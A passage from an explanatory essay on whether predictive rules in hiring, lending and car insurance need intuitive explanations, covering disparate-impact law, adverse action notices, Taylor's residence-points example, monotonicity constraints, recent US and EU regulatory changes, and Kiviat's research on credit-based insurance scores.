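Rejecting an unexplained rule by default gives employers a reason to investigate, since they can keep the rule if they explain it, but it also rewards them for inventing explanations. Housman gave his explanation about informed consumers in a single radio interview, and it might satisfy a judge who wanted only a plausible account. The default works better if employers must provide data that would have come out differently if the explanation were false, such as the within-group comparison.

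### The "manifest relationship" test

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the case that established disparate impact, the Supreme Court reviewed a power company's requirement that workers have a high-school diploma and pass general tests. The Court held that such requirements must have a "manifest relationship" to the job. A diploma is a single requirement, so it was clear what had to relate to the job. For a model with a thousand features, the standard could apply to the overall score or to every feature.

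Selbst and Barocas hold that the overall score on a hiring test can be enough, so the favourite song does not have to be justified separately. People who want each feature to make sense are asking for more than statistical validity, because they want grounds for judging whether the rule is acceptable.

The federal guidelines that Grimmelmann and Westreich cite accept three kinds of proof. An employer can test a sample of the work itself, such as typing for a typist. It can measure a trait that the job is known to require. Or it can show a statistical correlation between the selection method and performance, generally one that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Their court accepts the first two but does not accept the third by itself. With 30,000 workers, a correlation of about 0.011 would meet the 5% standard but would explain only about 0.01% of the variation in performance.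 An employer with a small sample would need a much larger correlation.

Testing a model one feature at a time is also difficult, because dozens of features may each contribute a little and the effect of one may depend on the others. Kim points out that including race or sex in a model can sometimes make its results more equal, which a reviewer would miss by looking at that feature alone. Kim would therefore measure the effect of the whole selection process, but would still ask what its correlations mean before accepting the employer's justification.

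According to a review on Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend new scholarship, whether anyone can explain a model is not a factor in existing disparate-impact analysis. The question wasn't pressing when employers used tests psychologists had designed to measure a particular ability. Banking regulators have gone further by asking for an understandable link between a feature and creditworthiness.

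### When different rules work equally well

Suppose a call centre wants to hire 40 of its 100 applicants. One model relies on applicants' browsers and another on their distance to work. Each picks 40 people, of whom 28 would stay a year. If 25 people are on both lists, 15 get a job only under the browser model and another 15 only under the distance model. The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of different models with similar accuracy the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

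An employer could easily tell a story for either model, saying that people who install browsers show initiative or that long commutes wear people out. Both stories could be true, but neither explains to a rejected applicant why the employer chose the model that excluded them. Retraining on a slightly different sample might also move weight from one feature to another that carries similar information. The employer would then need a new story, even though the model's predictions would be no better or worse.

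The choice of model can greatly affect fairness. Smithsonian magazine notes that minority workers tend to travel farther to their jobs, so the distance model could exclude more of them. The distance model has a much better explanation, but the browser model might be fairer. The third step of a disparate-impact case allows for this, since an applicant can win by showing that a less harmful method works. But in practice the employer holds the data needed to find one. In Grimmelmann and Westreich's hypothetical case, a lower court rules against the herbivores because they could not improve on a model that they had not built and did not understand.

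### Hiring software in court

Title VII does not require employers to explain their models, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The order could not repeal the statute, so applicants can still sue, but they are less likely to get help from an agency that can demand an employer's records.

The best-known lawsuit over hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, is against the software's maker. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none of them. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent proceed, and in May 2025 the judge let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The age claim may not settle how well anyone must explain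 a model, because a defendant in an age case can rely on any reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to show than business necessity.

States and cities have added their own rules. New York City has enforced a yearly bias audit requirement since 2023. The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different races and sexes, so they can reveal an unequal effect even if no one can explain it. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, which could give applicants what they need for a within-group comparison.

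Kim's more recent work puts less weight on explanations to individuals. In *Algorithmic Governance and Nondiscrimination Rights in the Workplace* (2025), Kim argues that individual data rights are of limited use because algorithmic discrimination is systemic, and sees more promise in broad regulatory oversight. The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) describes Kim's case for combining such oversight with discrimination law. An applicant who learns that an old browser lowered their score can judge whether the rule sounds silly, but can't tell from their own file whether it works or whom else it excludes.

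## Reasons for refusing credit

Title VII gives rejected job applicants no right to an explanation, but American lenders have had to give refused borrowers reasons since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age, marital status and several other traits. It also requires them to give "specific reasons" when they refuse someone credit, usually in a letter called an adverse action notice. According to Selbst and Barocas, Congress hoped that lenders who had to explain themselves would find it harder to discriminate, and that applicants would learn how to do better next time.

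Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now administers, gives lenders 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. A lender can't explain a refusal simply by writing that the score was too low or that the application fell short of its internal standards. The regulation includes a sample form with 24 reasons to tick, among them "no credit file" and "length of residence". Most lenders keep to this list because proper use of the form protects them legally.

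The official commentary on these notices, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to give reasons that they actually scored and not to leave out a principal one. This rules out Gillian Hadfield's suggestion that a bank could give any legitimate reason that fits the refusal. Under the commentary, a lender that marked someone down for "age of automobile" must give that reason, even if the applicant can't see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan.

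A lender that refuses credit "need not describe how or why" a factor counted. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant's stay was too short, so the applicant has to infer the rest. Someone refused over the age of their car may assume that it is too old and suggests a lack of money, when the lender's data instead show that people with new cars tend to have large car loans. The notice is still faithful, since it names a factor the model used, but the applicant judges the refusal by their own guess about why that factor counted.

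### Choosing which reasons to give

The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender that scores a dozen factors therefore has to choose which to report, and it may use any of several methods. It can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls.

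These methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal. Suppose an applicant gets 27 points for length of residence and 20 for length of employment. People who only just passed average 36 and 24, so the applicant falls short by 9 points on residence and 4 on employment, and residence is the main reason. All applicants average 33 and 30, so the shortfalls are 6 and 10, and employment is the main reason. Either notice would be accurate, but what the applicant tried to improve would depend on which one they received.

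The law professor Winnie Taylor (1980), in *Meeting the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's Specificity Requirement*, imagined a harder case, which Selbst and Barocas retell. A system adds up points for eight factors, such as occupation and whether the applicant has a telephone at home, and an applicant misses the pass mark by one point. One more point on any factor would have changed the decision, so all eight are principal reasons. A lender that lists only four has picked them more or less arbitrarily. Selbst and Barocas think this applicant would learn more if the lender described the whole system and told them they had missed by one point.

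They expect the same difficulty with methods such as LIME. Lenders would most want these methods for models that use a very large number of features, but a short list explains those models least.

### Thirty-nine points for a new address

Taylor also described a real scoring system of the period, which gave points for time at one's present address. The table uses those points to show what would happen to an applicant who always gets 100 points from other factors and needs 139 to pass. The 100 and 139 are invented.

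| Time at present address | Residence points | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 39 | 139 | Accepted |
| 6 months to 1 year 5 months | 30 | 130 | Refused |
| 1 year 6 months to 3 years 5 months | 27 | 127 | Refused |
| 3 years 6 months to 7 years 5 months | Below 39 | Below 139 | Refused |
| 7 years 6 months | 39 | 139 | Accepted |

The applicant loses nine points after six months at an address and three more after 18 months, and doesn't regain their first-week score until seven and a half years. If they moved next door after three years, they would gain 12 points and be accepted instead of refused.

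Selbst and Barocas use this system to show how hard a full explanation can be, because describing every such detail would probably overwhelm applicants. The residence table alone is easy to read, though, and anyone can use it to work out a score. It is hard to accept because most people regard a long stay as a sign of stability, and the rule conflicts with that view for the first few years of residence before becoming consistent with it.

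There are at least two possible explanations. People who have just moved may recently have passed a landlord's or mortgage lender's checks, which would be a good reason to trust them. Or the lender may have accepted new arrivals in the past only if they were unusually strong in other ways, so the ones in its records repaid well. In that case the rule would resemble the asthma rule, and the lender would discover the problem once it began accepting weaker applicants because of their 39 points. Both explanations are guesses, but a lender could test them by comparing new arrivals with settled borrowers who had similar finances and had gone through the same checks.

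The notice makes the problem worse. An applicant refused after seven months at an address reads "length of residence" and naturally concludes that seven months is too short. If they wait a year and apply again from the same address, their score will be three points lower.

Letting people experiment with a model can mislead them in a similar way. Credit Karma, a personal finance website, has a tool that shows users how their credit score might change if they opened a new card or took out a loan. Selbst and Barocas worry that people who play with such tools will settle on the simplest rule that fits the few changes they tried. In Taylor's system, someone who compared one year with three years would conclude that long stays hurt, while someone who compared three with eight would conclude the opposite.

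### Forcing the score to move one way

Lenders can prevent rules like this with a *monotonicity constraint*, which allows a score to move in only one direction as a feature rises. If the score f may only go up with a particular feature, the condition is:

f(a, other features) ≤ f(b, other features) whenever a ≤ b

Here a and b are two values of the feature, and the condition must hold for every possible combination of the other features, which are the same on both sides. Taylor's system violates this condition because five months at an address earns more points than seven. A score that meets it can still stay flat or jump, so the condition does not necessarily make a rule simple.

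Selbst and Barocas report that credit scoring models are commonly constrained so that moving towards an ideal customer's values never lowers an applicant's score, partly because this helps lenders to generate reasons automatically. A program can compare the applicant's values with the ideal customer's and report the four that differ most. If the notice lists "length of residence", it can then only mean "too short", which is how the applicant would naturally read it.

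The constraint's effect on accuracy depends on whether the pattern it forbids is real. Suppose a lender estimates risk from length of residence alone, using records of past borrowers grouped by length of residence into four groups of 100. A program that must not let estimated risk rise with time at an address will average neighbouring groups until the estimates no longer rise.

| Time at present address | Defaults per 100 past borrowers | Estimate with the constraint |
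|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 4 | 6.3 |
| 6 months to 1 year 5 months | 7 | 6.3 |
| 1 year 6 months to 3 years 5 months | 8 | 6.3 |
| 7 years 6 months or more | 4 | 4 |

If new applicants default at the same rates as the past borrowers, the unconstrained model has an AUC of 58.6% and the constrained one 54.0%. But with only 100 borrowers in each group, the good record of new arrivals could be luck. If the true rates are 8, 7, 6 and 4 per 100, the unconstrained model has an AUC of 50.5%, which is hardly better than guessing, and the constrained one 54.8%. Real models use many features, which would usually make both differences smaller. The constraint can never improve the fit to the past records, so a lender has to look at new borrowers to see whether it helped.

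The training methods that moved an image model's highlighting onto the clothing barely changed what the model relied on. A monotonicity constraint changes the rule itself, so the resulting tidier explanation is also accurate. But the constraint disadvantages people whom the model can no longer tell apart from riskier applicants. If the pattern in the table is real, the lender will treat new arrivals as having a 6.3% risk of default when only 4% of them default.

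A constraint encodes knowledge when evidence from outside the lender's own records supports its direction at every value of the feature, with the other features held equal. If two applicants have the same income, the one who owes more each month has less left over for a new loan. This is close to arithmetic, but a strict constraint could still go too far. A rule that less debt is always better would erase the lower scores for applicants with almost no debt, and most of the data scientists who tried GAM Changer found those lower scores sensible.

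The belief that people become better borrowers the longer they stay at one address is only an expectation until someone tests it. A lender that constrains its model to follow this belief could refit the model without the constraint, separately for several years of records. If the curve departs from the belief in the same way each time, the constraint is overriding evidence. The lender may still want a constraint like this, for example so that nobody loses points by paying off a debt, but it should then defend the constraint as a matter of fairness, not as a fact about risk.

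Selbst and Barocas think modern credit models are simpler than the one Taylor described, probably because of the duty to give reasons. Lenders have long limited themselves to fairly few features, most with an obvious link to default, such as past payments. They may have given up some accuracy for rules they can explain.

### What American regulators ask of lenders

For 15 years, American bank regulators recommended using intuition to check models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. They advised banks not to depend on statistical validation alone. Among other checks, banks were to use "expert judgment to check the intuition behind the outcomes" and confirm that the results made sense. This test is rarely written down. An expert who applied it to Taylor's table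 would probably object to the 39 points, but the objection would not show whether new arrivals are good borrowers.

In a 2017 bulletin on financial technology, the Federal Reserve gave more specific advice about new kinds of data, recommending that each factor have a "nexus" with creditworthiness. Past payments clearly meet this standard, but the furniture shop's lower-case typing would be hard to justify under it. Selbst and Barocas explain the advice as a legal precaution. A lender facing a disparate impact claim would have to show a business need for its model, which would be easier if the factors had an obvious link to repayment. It was less clear that the law required such a link for every factor.

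On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also rescinded other documents, including 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks should still examine whether a model is conceptually sound, compare its predictions with outcomes and monitor it over time, but the new text covers this far more briefly, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

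The new guidance is also weaker. The OCC says that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The guidance excludes generative AI, and the OCC describes it as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The bulletin recommending a nexus was not among the documents that the agencies rescinded in April 2026, but a change to Regulation B has removed much of its purpose. The CFPB published a final rule that month, and it took effect on 21 July. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule eliminates disparate impact from the regulation, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special-purpose credit programmes. Lenders therefore have less reason under Regulation B to worry about defending a strange factor that has an unequal effect. Home loans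 are a partial exception, because the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations have sued, arguing that the CFPB had no authority to drop disparate impact. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, and that the two sides are due to exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027. For now, lenders have to follow the amended regulation.

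The amendments do not change the duty to give reasons. The CFPB had issued two circulars on how that duty applies to complex models. In 2022 it warned lenders not to use models so complex that they could not give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. In 2023 it told them not to tick the nearest item on the sample form if the real reason was something else. It withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*.

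The two circulars were among 67 documents that the bureau withdrew together. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final, and the consumer-law organisation NCLC points out that the bureau did not dispute the documents' content. The effect on notices may be small, since the commentary still requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons. A lender that ticks a convenient but false reason is still breaking the rules, although the circulars' warning about complex models has been withdrawn.

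### What a refused customer can learn in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. Selbst and Barocas contrast this with the American notice, which lists the facts behind one outcome but does not describe the decision rule. When they wrote in 2018, scholars still disagreed about whether the GDPR created a right to an explanation.

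A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because the customer could not easily follow either. The Court suggested that a company could instead explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

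A company that objects that an explanation would reveal its trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The duty to explain can apply to credit bureaus as well as lenders, since the Court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

In the United States, an applicant who had lived at one address for three years and was refused under Taylor's system could be given only "length of residence" as the reason. After the 2025 ruling, a European lender would probably have to explain that three years earned 27 points, and that either a much shorter or a much longer stay would have been enough to pass. The applicant would see at once how odd the rule was and could use this to contest the decision, which the GDPR also allows.

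This explanation still leaves out why new arrivals score well. It is also unclear which changes a lender should mention. Selbst and Barocas discuss a proposal by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell to describe the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. The three-year resident could stay another four and a half years or move next door, and which change is smaller depends on how one measures it. Selbst and Barocas also object that such advice takes the rule for granted, because it helps people get round a bad rule but makes them responsible for doing so.

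### Records of why the rule was built

Selbst and Barocas would rather have developers document why they built a model as they did. Reviewers would learn the lender's goals and constraints, how these shaped the model, and how staff use the scores. For example, two lenders might use identical predictions of default, one to offer credit to people banks overlook and the other to find vulnerable people who will accept a high interest rate. A reviewer could condemn the second lender without looking at the model. Lenders can also use the same score differently. One might automatically reject everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 50%, while a credit union might have a loan officer consider anyone between 40% and 60%.

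Selbst and Barocas show how records could help with a strange rule by imagining Black applicants who sue a lender over its model. The model uses social media data that predict default, but nobody can say why. If the law required an intuitive link, the lender's engineer could only answer that "the data says so", and the lender would lose. With good records, the engineer might show that the team had also tried the model without social media data and found a larger racial gap. Or the records might show that more obvious factors worked equally well but were very expensive to measure. Selbst and Barocas find the cost justification harder to assess, and do not claim that either reason must win the case, but they think a court should be able to consider both.

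Useful records for Taylor's residence rule would show how many borrowers were in each group, why the developers divided the groups at six and 18 months, and whether they had found the same pattern in other years. The records might also show that the lender had vetted new arrivals more strictly, which would be a reason to distrust the 39 points. Comparing the rule with a monotonic version would show how much accuracy, if any, its strange shape added.

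Reviewers can use such records only if they can get them. Selbst and Barocas discuss one option, a public impact statement modelled on the reports that American agencies write before projects that may harm the environment. Companies would probably resist publishing their strategy and constraints. The GDPR already requires a private assessment when the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and companies must consult the data protection authority in some of these cases. In the United States, a lawsuit can force a lender to hand over documents. But the imagined social media case relies on disparate impact, so the 2026 change to Regulation B makes this way of getting records much less certain.

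Developers also write the records themselves, and a company that expects a lawsuit may word them to protect itself. Even honest records mainly show how carefully a team worked. A team could document every choice and still train its model on data that leave out everyone the lender had refused.

Selbst and Barocas accept that some rules will remain strange even with full documentation. Suppose the records showed that the developers had checked the residence pattern in five separate years, among borrowers who had all gone through the same vetting, and found it every time. This would be good evidence that the rule was valid, but nobody would yet know why new arrivals repaid so well. An applicant who had lived in the same place for three years could still reasonably object to losing 12 points for staying there.

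## Credit scores in car insurance

Most American car insurers use credit records to set prices, because drivers with poor credit make more claims. Researchers have checked this pattern far more thoroughly than Taylor's residence points, but nobody has established why it holds. Insurers and their critics have therefore argued for about thirty years over whether a rule that predicts claims well also needs an explanation.

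Insurers had long based prices on facts such as a driver's age, address, car and accidents. In the 1990s, companies that built credit scores for lenders began offering insurers a similar product. A credit-based insurance score uses the same kinds of information as a lending score, such as late payments and debts, but its developers choose the weights that best predict insurance losses. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 already let insurers consult credit reports, and by the mid-2000s most large car insurers were using the scores.

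Insurers usually combine the score with other features in a *generalized linear model*, a family that includes logistic regression. In its common form for pricing, the model multiplies a base cost by a factor for each feature:

expected cost = base cost × credit factor × accident factor × …

Suppose the base cost is $600 a year and two drivers both have a factor of 0.9 for a clean accident record. If the one with good credit has a credit factor of 1 and the other 1.5, their expected costs are $540 and $810.

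In 2004 the Texas insurance department reported that the 10% of drivers with the worst credit scores typically cost 1.5 to 2 times as much in claims as the 10% with the best. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) analysed data from five insurers and found that the scores predicted both the number of claims and their total cost. The scores also predicted claims within each racial and ethnic group, a test that the Utah call centre's browser rule would have failed.

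Black and Hispanic drivers had lower scores on average, so using the scores raised their average predicted risk by 10% and 4.2%. When the FTC added race to the model, these figures fell only to 8.9% and 3.5%, which suggests that the scores were mostly not standing in for race. The FTC also considered several explanations for the link between credit and claims, but concluded that it lacked the evidence to tell which, if any, was right.

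### Why prediction did not satisfy lawmakers

The sociologist Barbara Kiviat used the political debate over these scores to study when people accept a predictive rule as fair. According to her 2019 paper, *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices*, policymakers objected when the score's distinctions did not match their ideas of good and bad behaviour, or when the likely reason for the prediction implied that insurers were charging people for things that were not really their fault.

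A driver can have a low credit score because of reckless spending or because of a hospital bill. The model treats both kinds of driver alike when their scores are the same, but most legislators would not. To decide whether a higher price was fair, legislators needed some idea of why people with low scores made more claims, and a statistical table could not provide one.

Kiviat (2021) writes in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* that when the mathematical argument did not fully convince policymakers, insurers repeatedly told them that credit scores were a sign of personal responsibility. The insurers' reasoning was that people who are careful with money are also careful on the road.

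Unlike the story about iPhone owners' wealth, this one makes its rule look fair as well as valid, because it suggests that careless people deserve to pay more. Anyone who accepts it can answer both of the policymakers' objections, at least for drivers who damaged their own credit.

This account fit less well for drivers whose credit had suffered through bad luck, and many states made exceptions for them. A model law from the National Council of Insurance Legislators, amended in 2009, requires insurers to make reasonable exceptions on request for people whose credit was hurt by, for example, serious illness, divorce, identity theft or job loss. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts go further and do not let car insurers use credit at all.

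Kiviat calls the policymakers' response "de-commensuration". A credit score puts very different people on a single scale, and policymakers removed some people from that scale because their circumstances seemed morally different.

### What the hardship exceptions assume

The exceptions are easy to defend as compassionate, but whether they also make prices more accurate depends on why poor credit predicts claims. If the reason is that poor credit reflects carelessness, a careful driver who lost a job should be no riskier than before. But poor credit might instead predict claims because people who are short of money claim for small repairs that others would pay for themselves. A driver who lost a job would then be likely to claim more too, even if the job loss wasn't their fault, and the exception would make their price less accurate.

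Suppose that a quarter of drivers with poor credit got it through illness or losing a job. The figures below are invented.

| Claims per 1,000 drivers | If carelessness explains the pattern | If lack of money explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Good credit | 50 | 50 |
| Poor credit after a hardship | 50 | 80 |
| Poor credit for other reasons | 90 | 80 |
| All drivers with poor credit | 80 | 80 |

An insurer that looks only at scores sees the first and last rows, which are the same in both columns. If carelessness is the cause, the insurer has been overcharging the drivers who suffered a hardship, and an exception corrects the error. If lack of money is the cause, those drivers do make 80 claims per 1,000, and an exception makes other customers pay part of their costs. Legislators might still want the exception, but they would have to defend it on grounds of fairness, as would a lender who forces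 a credit score to move in one direction against the evidence.

Insurers could test this by following the claims of people who ask for an exception, although those people may differ from others who suffered a hardship and never asked. They could also compare small claims with large ones, since a driver who is short of money has no particular reason to cause more serious crashes. In a 2017 test of a related idea, Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum reported that insurance scores did not act as a proxy for income when predicting car claims. That is evidence against one rival explanation, but it doesn't show that responsibility is the right one. It also doesn't rule out a shortage of cash, which can affect people with good incomes.

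The responsibility story had much of its political influence long before that study appeared. Policymakers could accept it because it sounded right and fitted their views about who deserves what, whether or not it was true.

### A survey about data that predict

Kiviat's 2021 article looks at whether ordinary Americans reason the same way. In February 2019 the polling company YouGov asked 1,095 adults Kiviat's questions, and Kiviat weighted the answers to represent the country. Each person read about a car insurer that wanted to predict claims and a lender that wanted to predict unpaid loans. Customers who looked risky would pay more or be turned away.

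Each person then rated 16 kinds of data for each company on a five-point scale from very unfair to very fair. The instructions stated that the companies had done statistical analysis and that every kind of data helped with the prediction. If a good prediction were enough to make a rule fair, people should have rated all the data about equally.

They did not. The table gives the share who called each use somewhat or very fair.

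| Kind of data | For a car insurer | For a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding tickets | 75% | 33% |
| Credit report or score | 36% | 68% |

Most people accepted each kind of record, credit or police, for one purpose but not the other, although the instructions described it as predictive for both. People were therefore not objecting to either kind of record as such.

About three-quarters of respondents thought it fair for insurers to use accident history in setting prices, and a similar share thought it unfair to use grocery purchases. Web browsing, social media activity, race and sex also ranked near the bottom for fairness. The response to grocery purchases was at odds with scholars' suggestion that Americans would be more comfortable with data about what people do than with data about what they are, because people can choose their behaviour.

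Opinion on other data was split. Thirty-six percent thought it fair for lenders to consider how many addresses a person has had, and 37% thought it unfair. Twenty percent thought it very fair for insurers to use data from a device that records hard braking and sharp turns, and 19% thought it very unfair.

All respondents were told that the data were predictive, so the survey can't show how much this information affected their ratings. Kiviat thinks it probably made people more favourable, although some refused to believe the data were predictive. The questions also left out how prices would change for different groups, which might have moved opinion in either direction.

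### Logical relatedness

Kiviat asked people to explain some of their ratings in their own words. Those who thought a use was fair most often said that the data were related to what the company wanted to predict. A few cited the statistics, but many more explained why the relationship made sense. Kiviat calls this *logical relatedness*, which means the same thing as intuitive plausibility.

People connected the data to the predicted behavior in two ways. Some reasoned from similar situations, arguing that someone who doesn't pay the television bill probably won't repay a loan either. Others took the data as a sign of character. One wrote that a person who is responsible with credit is more likely to drive responsibly, and insurers make the same argument. Another thought that people who seldom move are stable and so more likely to repay.

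People can justify many more connections by appealing to character than by pointing to similar situations. Paying a television bill resembles repaying a loan, but using a credit card is nothing like driving through a junction, so people who connect them need a trait that somebody shows in both. Kiviat notes that people described such traits in words like "reckless" and "trustworthy", which also express praise or blame. With a flexible enough idea of character, a person can connect almost any behaviour to almost any outcome, as commentators did when they linked using Firefox to having initiative.

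Shared stories also seem to explain why the ratings depended on the company. People can easily say why speeding tickets matter to a car insurer. To connect tickets to a loan, they have to suppose that a reckless driver is reckless in general and will therefore neglect payments. Fewer people found this convincing, and most had no story linking tickets to groceries.

### Grouping people who are morally different

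People who thought a use was unfair sometimes said that the data were irrelevant. One wrote that missing a credit card payment would not affect how safely they drove. More often, they complained that the data grouped people who had behaved well with people who had behaved badly. Someone may have moved house because they were evicted, or because they were starting college, taking a better job or following army orders. Kiviat calls such categories "morally heterogeneous".

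This differs from the general complaint about judging individuals by group averages. Data on hard braking also groups different drivers together, since a careful driver may brake hard to avoid a child, but respondents seldom raised this. They worried much more about data on when people drive, because late-night drivers include both people coming from bars and people going to work. As one put it, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer." Half of respondents thought it fair for insurers to use data on how people drive, but only about 30% thought the same of data on when they drive.

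In principle, an insurer could answer the complaint by dividing the category. If it knew why each person was driving at midnight, it could treat nurses differently from people who had been drinking. But it would have to ask customers far more about their lives, and the questions might bother people as much as the crude category did. Hardship exceptions already have this problem, since a driver has to tell the insurer about a divorce or an illness to benefit from one.

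Relatedness is mainly a test of validity and moral grouping is mainly a test of fairness, but respondents often did not separate the two. One person who objected to counting addresses wrote that the number was not a reliable indicator by itself and was therefore unfair, although the instructions had said that it helped to predict claims. This person seems to have been troubled that "sometimes moving is good, sometimes not". That is true, but frequent movers can still make more claims on average.

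The same two tests would explain why people disagree about credit scores. People who believe responsibility is a general trait would tend to see the scores as relevant, and people who think poor credit is often the result of bad luck would tend to see them as unfair.

### What the commissioners' drafts asked insurers to explain

Car insurance prices in the United States must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, and state insurance commissioners enforce this. Their association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), cannot make law, but it writes guidance that states can use. Around 2018 it asked a task force to draft a white paper on how to review the models used to set car and home insurance prices. Kiviat presented the survey to the task force's "book club" in June 2019, while members were still revising the white paper.

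The NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force* (2019), a set of meeting papers for members, includes the draft of 15 October 2019. The draft called for insurers to describe a "logical and intuitive relationship to cost" for each factor in a pricing plan. The task force adopted the final version, the NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), in September 2020, and its parent committee adopted it in December.

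| What reviewers should look for | October 2019 draft | Adopted version |
|---|---|---|
| A factor's relationship to cost | "Logical and intuitive" | "Rational" |
| The direction of the relationship | As expected | As expected |
| An explanation beyond correlation | Yes | Yes |
| Possible causes | Relevant, but proof not expected | Possibly relevant, but proof not expected |
| If the insurer has no rational explanation | Closer scrutiny may be appropriate | Closer scrutiny may be appropriate |

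The task force gave the example of an insurer that uses data on murder or theft to predict wind damage. Such an insurer should provide support and a rational explanation for doing so. Reviewers should also watch for unfamiliar factors and try to understand how they relate to claims.

The white paper ranks each request for information from 1, needed at the start of a review, to 4, needed only when serious concerns remain. An account of how each factor relates to the risk of loss is at level 2. The fuller explanation of why a factor should raise or lower claims is at level 3, so reviewers would normally ask for it only if earlier answers left concerns. The adopted version also lists topics that commissioners might take up later, including the importance of causality compared with correlation and guidance for states that want a "causal or rational explanation" of a factor. The commissioners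 thus kept the request for an explanation but did not settle how to judge the answer.

A credit score is particularly hard to review in this way. The insurer's model uses it as a single number, but another model, often from an outside company, calculates that number from many facts. The white paper advises reviewers to examine this other model as they would the main one and to get a list of its inputs, but acknowledges that they may not be able to get the data needed to reproduce a credit score. A reviewer could accept a sensible explanation based on "credit" without learning whether the score depends mostly on missed payments or on something less intuitive.

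### From "intuitive" to "rational"

Insurers' allies welcomed the change to "rational". In *CAS Task Force Draft White Paper, Exposed 6-12-2020*, a letter from the free-market R Street Institute, Lehmann (2020) praised it because reliable factors may turn out to be counterintuitive. But the sentence Lehmann praised still asked for results consistent with the expected direction, which would rule out a counterintuitive factor. The new word may help an insurer whose result looks odd until someone explains it, but does little for one with a nonintuitive factor.

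Actuaries preferred to require that a factor be related to expected losses. The American Academy of Actuaries' *CASTF Regulatory Review of Predictive Models White Paper* (2019) criticized "rational explanation" as less precise than that requirement. The Academy's *CASTF Draft* (July 2020) argued that a relationship to loss in historical data is itself a key rational relationship. If reviewers accept that definition, any factor that predicts well is rational, and asking for an explanation adds nothing to asking for statistics.

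### The case for correlation

In March 2020 the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade group, rejected the whole approach. It objected that the draft, with no basis in law, directed regulators to demand causation or intuitiveness for every factor. According to NAMIC, courts judge a factor by how accurately it predicts, and actuarial standards rest on correlation. It also argued that the line between causal and non-causal factors is unclear, and that charging safer customers less is fair to them and keeps insurers solvent.

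The objection about causation was partly overstated, since the October draft said that nobody expected insurers to prove causation. But NAMIC and the R Street Institute both quoted another passage, in which regulators ask for a "basic, causal understanding" of how factors relate to risk. An insurer could reasonably wonder how to document that understanding without evidence of causes.

The practical argument for correlation is stronger. Insurers need prices that cover next year's claims, and they can check a prediction against those claims whether or not they understand it. If one insurer ignores a factor that predicts claims, a competitor can use it to attract safer customers, leaving the first insurer with riskier ones at prices that are too low.

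The R Street Institute's *Predictive Model White Paper, Exposed 10-15-2019* (2019) adds that better predictions help risky drivers find cover. Through the 1980s, up to half of drivers in some states had to buy insurance from "residual markets", which serve people whom ordinary insurers turn away. By 2018, these made up less than 0.1% of the market in 34 of the 50 states. R Street directly credits models such as credit-based insurance scores for this decline. It may be right, but much else changed in those decades, and the letter gives no evidence that isolates the scores' effect. R Street also warns regulators in the letter that causality is notoriously difficult to prove.

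NAMIC also argued, reasonably, that elected legislatures should decide which factors are unfair, not regulators with a white paper. The white paper partly met this objection by stating that its guidance could not change the law. The issue later reached court in Washington State, after the commissioner banned the use of credit scores in insurance. A judge overturned the permanent ban in 2022, finding that the commissioner had exceeded the office's authority.

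### What an explanation would add

An insurer that tests many factors can find one that correlates with claims only by chance. The task force imagined a company that tests 1,000 similar factors and keeps the one with the lowest p-value, 0.001. A p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least that strong if the factor had no relationship to claims. If all 1,000 factors were useless and independent of one another, the chance that at least one would have a p-value that low is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The result is therefore very weak evidence that the factor predicts claims, though it would be strong evidence if the company had tested only that factor.

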